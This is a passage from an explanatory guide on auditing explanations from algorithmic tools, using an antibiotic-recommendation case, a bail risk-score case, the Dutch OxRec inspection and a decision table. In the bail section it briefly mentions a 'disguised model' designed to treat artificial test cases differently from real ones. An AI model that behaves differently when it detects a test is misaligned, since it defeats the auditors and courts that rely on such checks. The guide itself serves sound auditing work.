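Hospital stays can also rank first in real models. *Risk prediction of carbapenem-resistant Pseudomonas aeruginosa infection in children* reports a SHAP ranking with length of hospital stay first, well ahead of earlier treatment with carbapenems, the drug group that includes meropenem.

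#### Twelve runs

The reviewer recomputes the attribution with three sets of reference data and four random seeds. Each seed draws a different sample of 100 patients. Because the formula is a simple sum, the attribution to an input is its weight multiplied by the share of reference patients who do not have it. In the first run, 81 of the 100 had not been in hospital, so the stay gets 8 × 0.81 = 6.48 points. The table shows these counts in brackets:

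| Reference data | Seed | Hospital stay | Antibiotics | Catheter | Top reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults admitted with a urinary infection | 1 | 6.48 (81) | 5.11 (73) | 3.90 (78) | Hospital stay |
| | 2 | 6.24 (78) | 5.32 (76) | 4.05 (81) | Hospital stay |
| | 3 | 6.64 (83) | 5.39 (77) | 3.95 (79) | Hospital stay |
| | 4 | 6.32 (79) | 5.04 (72) | 3.80 (76) | Hospital stay |
| Cancer patients admitted with a urinary infection | 1 | 4.32 (54) | 3.85 (55) | 3.45 (69) | Hospital stay |
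| | 2 | 3.76 (47) | 4.13 (59) | 3.60 (72) | Antibiotics |
| | 3 | 3.84 (48) | 4.06 (58) | 3.35 (67) | Antibiotics |
| | 4 | 3.60 (45) | 3.92 (56) | 3.65 (73) | Antibiotics |
| Patients now on the cancer ward | 1 | 0.96 (12) | 3.36 (48) | 3.10 (62) | Antibiotics |
| | 2 | 0.72 (9) | 3.57 (51) | 2.95 (59) | Antibiotics |
| | 3 | 1.12 (14) | 3.15 (45) | 3.30 (66) | Catheter |
| | 4 | 0.88 (11) | 3.50 (50) | 3.05 (61) | Antibiotics |

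The hospital stay ranks first in 5 of 12 runs. Picking the top input at random from the three would put it first in about 4 runs.

How often the hospital stay ranks first depends on the reference data. It does so in all four runs with the first set, in one with the second and in none with the third. Few adults with a urinary infection have recently been in hospital, so a stay makes this patient stand out among them, but much less so among people with cancer. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026), a real study of cancer patients in hospital with infections, reported that about half had been in hospital during the previous year.

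The choice of seed matters mainly when two inputs are nearly tied. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) recommends using as much reference data as possible, perhaps the whole training set, but still advises care with exact rankings. Suppose the reviewer uses all the hospital's cancer patients with urinary infections as reference data, of whom 51% had a recent stay and 43% had recent antibiotics. The stay then gets 3.92 points and the antibiotics 3.99. This result no longer depends on a seed, but the difference is too small to call either one the main reason.

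#### Removing the hospital stay

The reviewer then changes the patient's record and runs the tool again:

| Change to the record | Risk | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | Meropenem |
| Remove the hospital stay | 16% | Meropenem |
| Remove the antibiotics | 17% | Meropenem |
| Remove both | 9% | Ceftriaxone |

The altered records are realistic, since many people with catheters take antibiotics without going into hospital. The hospital stay does add 8 points to the risk, so the explanation is accurate on that point, but the tool would have recommended meropenem without the stay.

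#### The vendor's best reply

The vendor can object that 5 out of 12 is an arbitrary figure, since Hwang and colleagues agree that changing the reference data changes the quantity that SHAP estimates. With the vendor's usual reference data, all adults with a urinary infection, the hospital stay ranked first every time. The reviewer lowered the total by adding two sets of reference data in which hospital stays are common.

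The vendor can add that people who have been in hospital have often had antibiotics too. When inputs are correlated in this way, the proof by Caraker and colleagues rules out any ranking that is faithful, stable and free of ties, so nobody could meet the reviewer's standard.

Much of this objection is right. A reviewer could raise or lower the total by choosing other reference data, so the review should report the three sets separately. But the screen did not show which comparison it used, and a doctor treating a cancer patient could reasonably have assumed a different one. The vendor could also have shown overlapping inputs as tied. The objection does not affect the direct test, which uses no reference data.

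The ranking may also change when the vendor retrains the tool. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) describes an extreme example using data from the Framingham heart study. The two blood pressure readings ranked as the most important inputs in one model and at the bottom in some of the others.

#### What the doctor may write

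The doctor may record what the tool did:

The antibiotic tool estimated a 24% risk of resistance to ceftriaxone and recommended meropenem. It listed a recent hospital stay as the main reason.

She should not write "I chose meropenem because of her recent hospital stay". The tool would have made the same recommendation without the stay, and its explanation is not medical evidence anyway.

Meropenem may still be the right drug on other grounds. The relevant US guideline, *Clinical Practice Guideline by Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA)* (Trautner, Cortés-Penfield and colleagues, 2025), recommends avoiding any antibiotic that failed in laboratory tests against bacteria from the patient's urine in the past three to six months, according to a summary in The Hospitalist. The review behind the guideline found that an antibiotic chosen to match an earlier culture was at least seven times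 as likely to be active against the new infection.

Suppose this patient had a urine culture four months ago, and it grew bacteria that resisted ceftriaxone but not meropenem. The tool does not use culture results, so this evidence is independent of everything on the screen. It is a good reason to avoid ceftriaxone. It doesn't prove that meropenem is the only alternative, and the doctor still has to consider allergies and interactions with other drugs. Guideline Central adds that the guideline suggests switching to a more targeted antibiotic as soon as the new culture results allow it. The doctor could therefore write:

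> I chose meropenem because a urine culture four months ago grew bacteria resistant to ceftriaxone. I will review this when the new culture results arrive.

Evidence that the tool works could also support the recommendation, but only if it comes from patients like this one. Gohil and colleagues analysed data from 36,861 cancer patients in four trials that randomly assigned whole hospitals to an antibiotic programme or routine care. When a doctor ordered a broad-spectrum drug for a patient whose estimated risk of a resistant infection was below 10%, the software recommended a standard one. Use of broad-spectrum drugs in the first three days fell by 17% to 27%, with no evidence of more transfers to intensive care or longer stays.

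Those trials are a good model for validating a prescribing tool, though the programme also included education and personal feedback, so the prompts may not explain all of the effect. However, the trials tested advice to use a standard drug in low-risk patients, not whether patients with an estimated risk above 10% do better on a broad-spectrum drug. For this patient, the hospital should ask the vendor how many people with estimates near 24% had resistant infections. Even if the estimate is accurate, ceftriaxone would work against the bacteria in about three out of four such patients.

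### A contested risk score

The 23-year-old man at the bail hearing has a score of 8 out of 10, which the tool rates as high risk. The explanation lists his four earlier arrests, his age and his lack of a steady job, but not his postcode, which his lawyer suspects the tool uses. The judge orders the vendor to let an independent expert run the tool.

The expert randomly selects 200 real files of defendants who live elsewhere, replaces each person's postcode with his, and changes nothing else:

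| Rating with the real postcode | Low with his postcode | High with his postcode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 104 | 26 | 130 |
| High | 4 | 66 | 70 |
| Total | 108 | 92 | 200 |

The number of high ratings rises from 70 to 92, or from 35% to 46%. The net shift is therefore 11 percentage points:

$$\frac{26-4}{200}=0.11$$

#### What the 26-to-4 split shows

The tool always gives the same file the same rating, and the expert changed only the postcode, so the postcode must have caused all 30 changes in rating. No statistical test is needed to show that the tool uses the postcode.

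The split shows that his postcode mostly raises ratings. If a change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 4 would occur only about 6 times in 100,000. Allowing for the random choice of files, the net shift is probably between about 6 and 16 points. The four ratings that fell may belong to people whose postcodes raise ratings even more than his does. The expert can check this.

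The net shift alone would understate how much the postcode matters. If 15 ratings had risen and 15 had fallen, the net shift would be zero, but the postcode would still have changed 15% of the ratings.

The vendor may have displayed only the top three of many inputs, in which case the list could be accurate and still not reveal that the postcode can decide a rating. The expert should also rerun the defendant's own file with other postcodes. If his rating falls to low, he has direct evidence that where he lives affected it. If it stays high, he has still shown that the postcode can decide a rating, but he has much weaker evidence that it affected his own.

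#### A real dispute about neighbourhood scores

Dutch probation staff used a tool called OxRec about 43,500 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a February 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate, examined OxRec's use of a neighbourhood score and income. Both may indirectly disadvantage people with a migration background.

The probation service had argued that the neighbourhood score had minimal impact because it moved the estimated risk by only 0–2% on average. The average doesn't establish this, because the tool sorts people into categories. It rates the risk of any reoffending as low below 30%, medium from 30% to 50% and high above that, so a small increase could move a person at 29% from low to medium. A swap test like the expert's would measure how often this happens.

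The inspectors also argued that if the score has so little effect, it probably does not make the tool much more accurate, which makes it harder to justify. Nobody had compared the tool's accuracy with and without the score. The service's director defended the earlier decision, saying there had been enough scientific evidence at the time to treat neighbourhood and income as relevant, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). The service has since stopped using OxRec. In a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government said that using neighbourhood and income as inputs can be justified under strict conditions.

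OxRec's formula is public and fairly simple, but that did not help the staff who had to use it, because the software did not show them which inputs had contributed most to a rating.

#### The vendor's best reply

The vendor can argue that the altered files do not describe real people. For example, a file might combine the defendant's inner-city postcode with a job on a farm 100 miles away. The tool's training data may not include such a combination, so its output could be erratic. A model that was not disguised might therefore still treat artificial cases differently, as a disguised model is designed to do.

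The OxRec inspection shows why this objection is serious. The inspectors found errors in the software and ran all 2.9 million possible combinations of inputs through the correct and faulty versions. The two versions gave different categories for general reoffending in about 21% of the combinations. DutchNews.nl reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time". But the simulation counted very rare combinations as heavily as common ones, and the inspectors did not check which real ratings had changed, so the share of real people affected could be higher or lower.

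The expert started from real files, which helps, but each file became partly artificial once its postcode changed.

#### Comparing real, similar defendants

The expert can answer the objection by leaving the files unaltered. She finds 100 real defendants from his postcode and pairs each with a real defendant from elsewhere who has the same number of earlier arrests, the same type of charge and the same employment status, and whose age is within two years. These are the tool's ratings:

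| | Person from elsewhere rated low | Person from elsewhere rated high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person from his postcode rated low | 48 | 4 | 52 |
| Person from his postcode rated high | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The tool rates 48% of the people from his postcode as high risk, compared with 34% of the similar people from elsewhere, a gap of 14 points. If both members of a pair were equally likely to get the higher rating, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would occur about 4 times in 1,000. The gap is close to the 11 points from the altered files, so strange combinations of inputs are unlikely to fully explain the 11-point result.

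This comparison resembles situation testing, a legal method for investigating discrimination. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) describe a version that compares a complainant with several similar people from each group, because a single pair might differ by chance. They note that courts often ask for measures of uncertainty for the same reason.

Real comparisons have their own weaknesses:

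- **The pairs may differ in other ways.** If people from his postcode more often have a drug conviction, and the tool uses that, it could account for some of the gap. Only pairs that match on every input except postcode would rule this out, and there may be very few.
- **Matching can hide part of the problem.** If police patrol his neighbourhood more heavily, he may have four arrests where someone elsewhere would have two for the same behaviour. Pairing him with someone who also has four arrests treats that difference as fair.
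- **A gap between postcodes is not a gap between races.** The defendant would need information about each person's race to show that the tool disadvantages a racial group.
- **The higher ratings may be accurate.** The comparison does not show whether people from his postcode are rearrested more often. Even rearrest records could mislead, because they partly reflect where police look.

Alvarez and Ruggieri try to deal with the matching problem by estimating how a complainant's other inputs would have differed too. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. Ordinary situation testing compares her with men who have similar figures. Alvarez and Ruggieri assume that gender affects both figures, so they compare her with men who have a salary of about 50,796 and a balance of about 13,852. They found more cases of possible discrimination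 this way than with the ordinary method, but the result depends on causal assumptions that the other side can dispute.

Police in Durham, England, used HART, a risk tool that relied partly on postcode data. A 2017 study of the tool, quoted by Fair Trials, warned of a "feedback loop". If police respond to its forecasts by concentrating on high-risk postcodes, they will find more offenders there, and the new data will make those postcodes look even riskier.

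The defendant can therefore show that the tool uses his postcode, that postcode usually counts against people, and that the explanation did not reveal this. He has not shown that the tool discriminates by race or that his own risk is low. The judge should not treat the explanation as evidence that postcode played no part, and should decide separately how much weight the score deserves.

### Decision table

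A reader can disregard an explanation without rejecting the recommendation or score that came with it. When a review fits several rows, the reader should follow the most cautious one.

| What the review found | Decision | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| An independent reviewer found the same top reason across reruns and reasonable reference data, and changing it in realistic records changes the decision | Give it weight | Cite it as a reason for the tool's output, and name the comparison. Do not present it as a medical reason or a cause. |
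| The top reason changes with the reference data (the antibiotic case) | Use it only as a prompt | Report each comparison separately and test the disputed inputs |
| Changing the top reason alone leaves the decision the same, but changing it together with another input reverses it (the antibiotic case) | Use it only as a prompt | Mention both inputs or neither, and look for independent grounds |
| Nobody independent can run the tool, but the provider and the reader want the same outcome | Use it only as a prompt | Check that the listed inputs are correct, and ask for validation results |
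| The top reason changes between identical reruns | Disregard the ranking | Ask for an exact calculation or more reference data |
| An input that the explanation leaves out can change the decision (the bail case) | Disregard it as evidence about that input | Rely on the direct test and on comparisons of real cases |
| Nobody independent can run the tool, and the provider gains if the reader believes the explanation | Disregard it | Ask for access, or for records of real decisions |
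| The provider cannot reproduce the explanation from its logs | Disregard it | Ask what changed, and judge the decision on other evidence |
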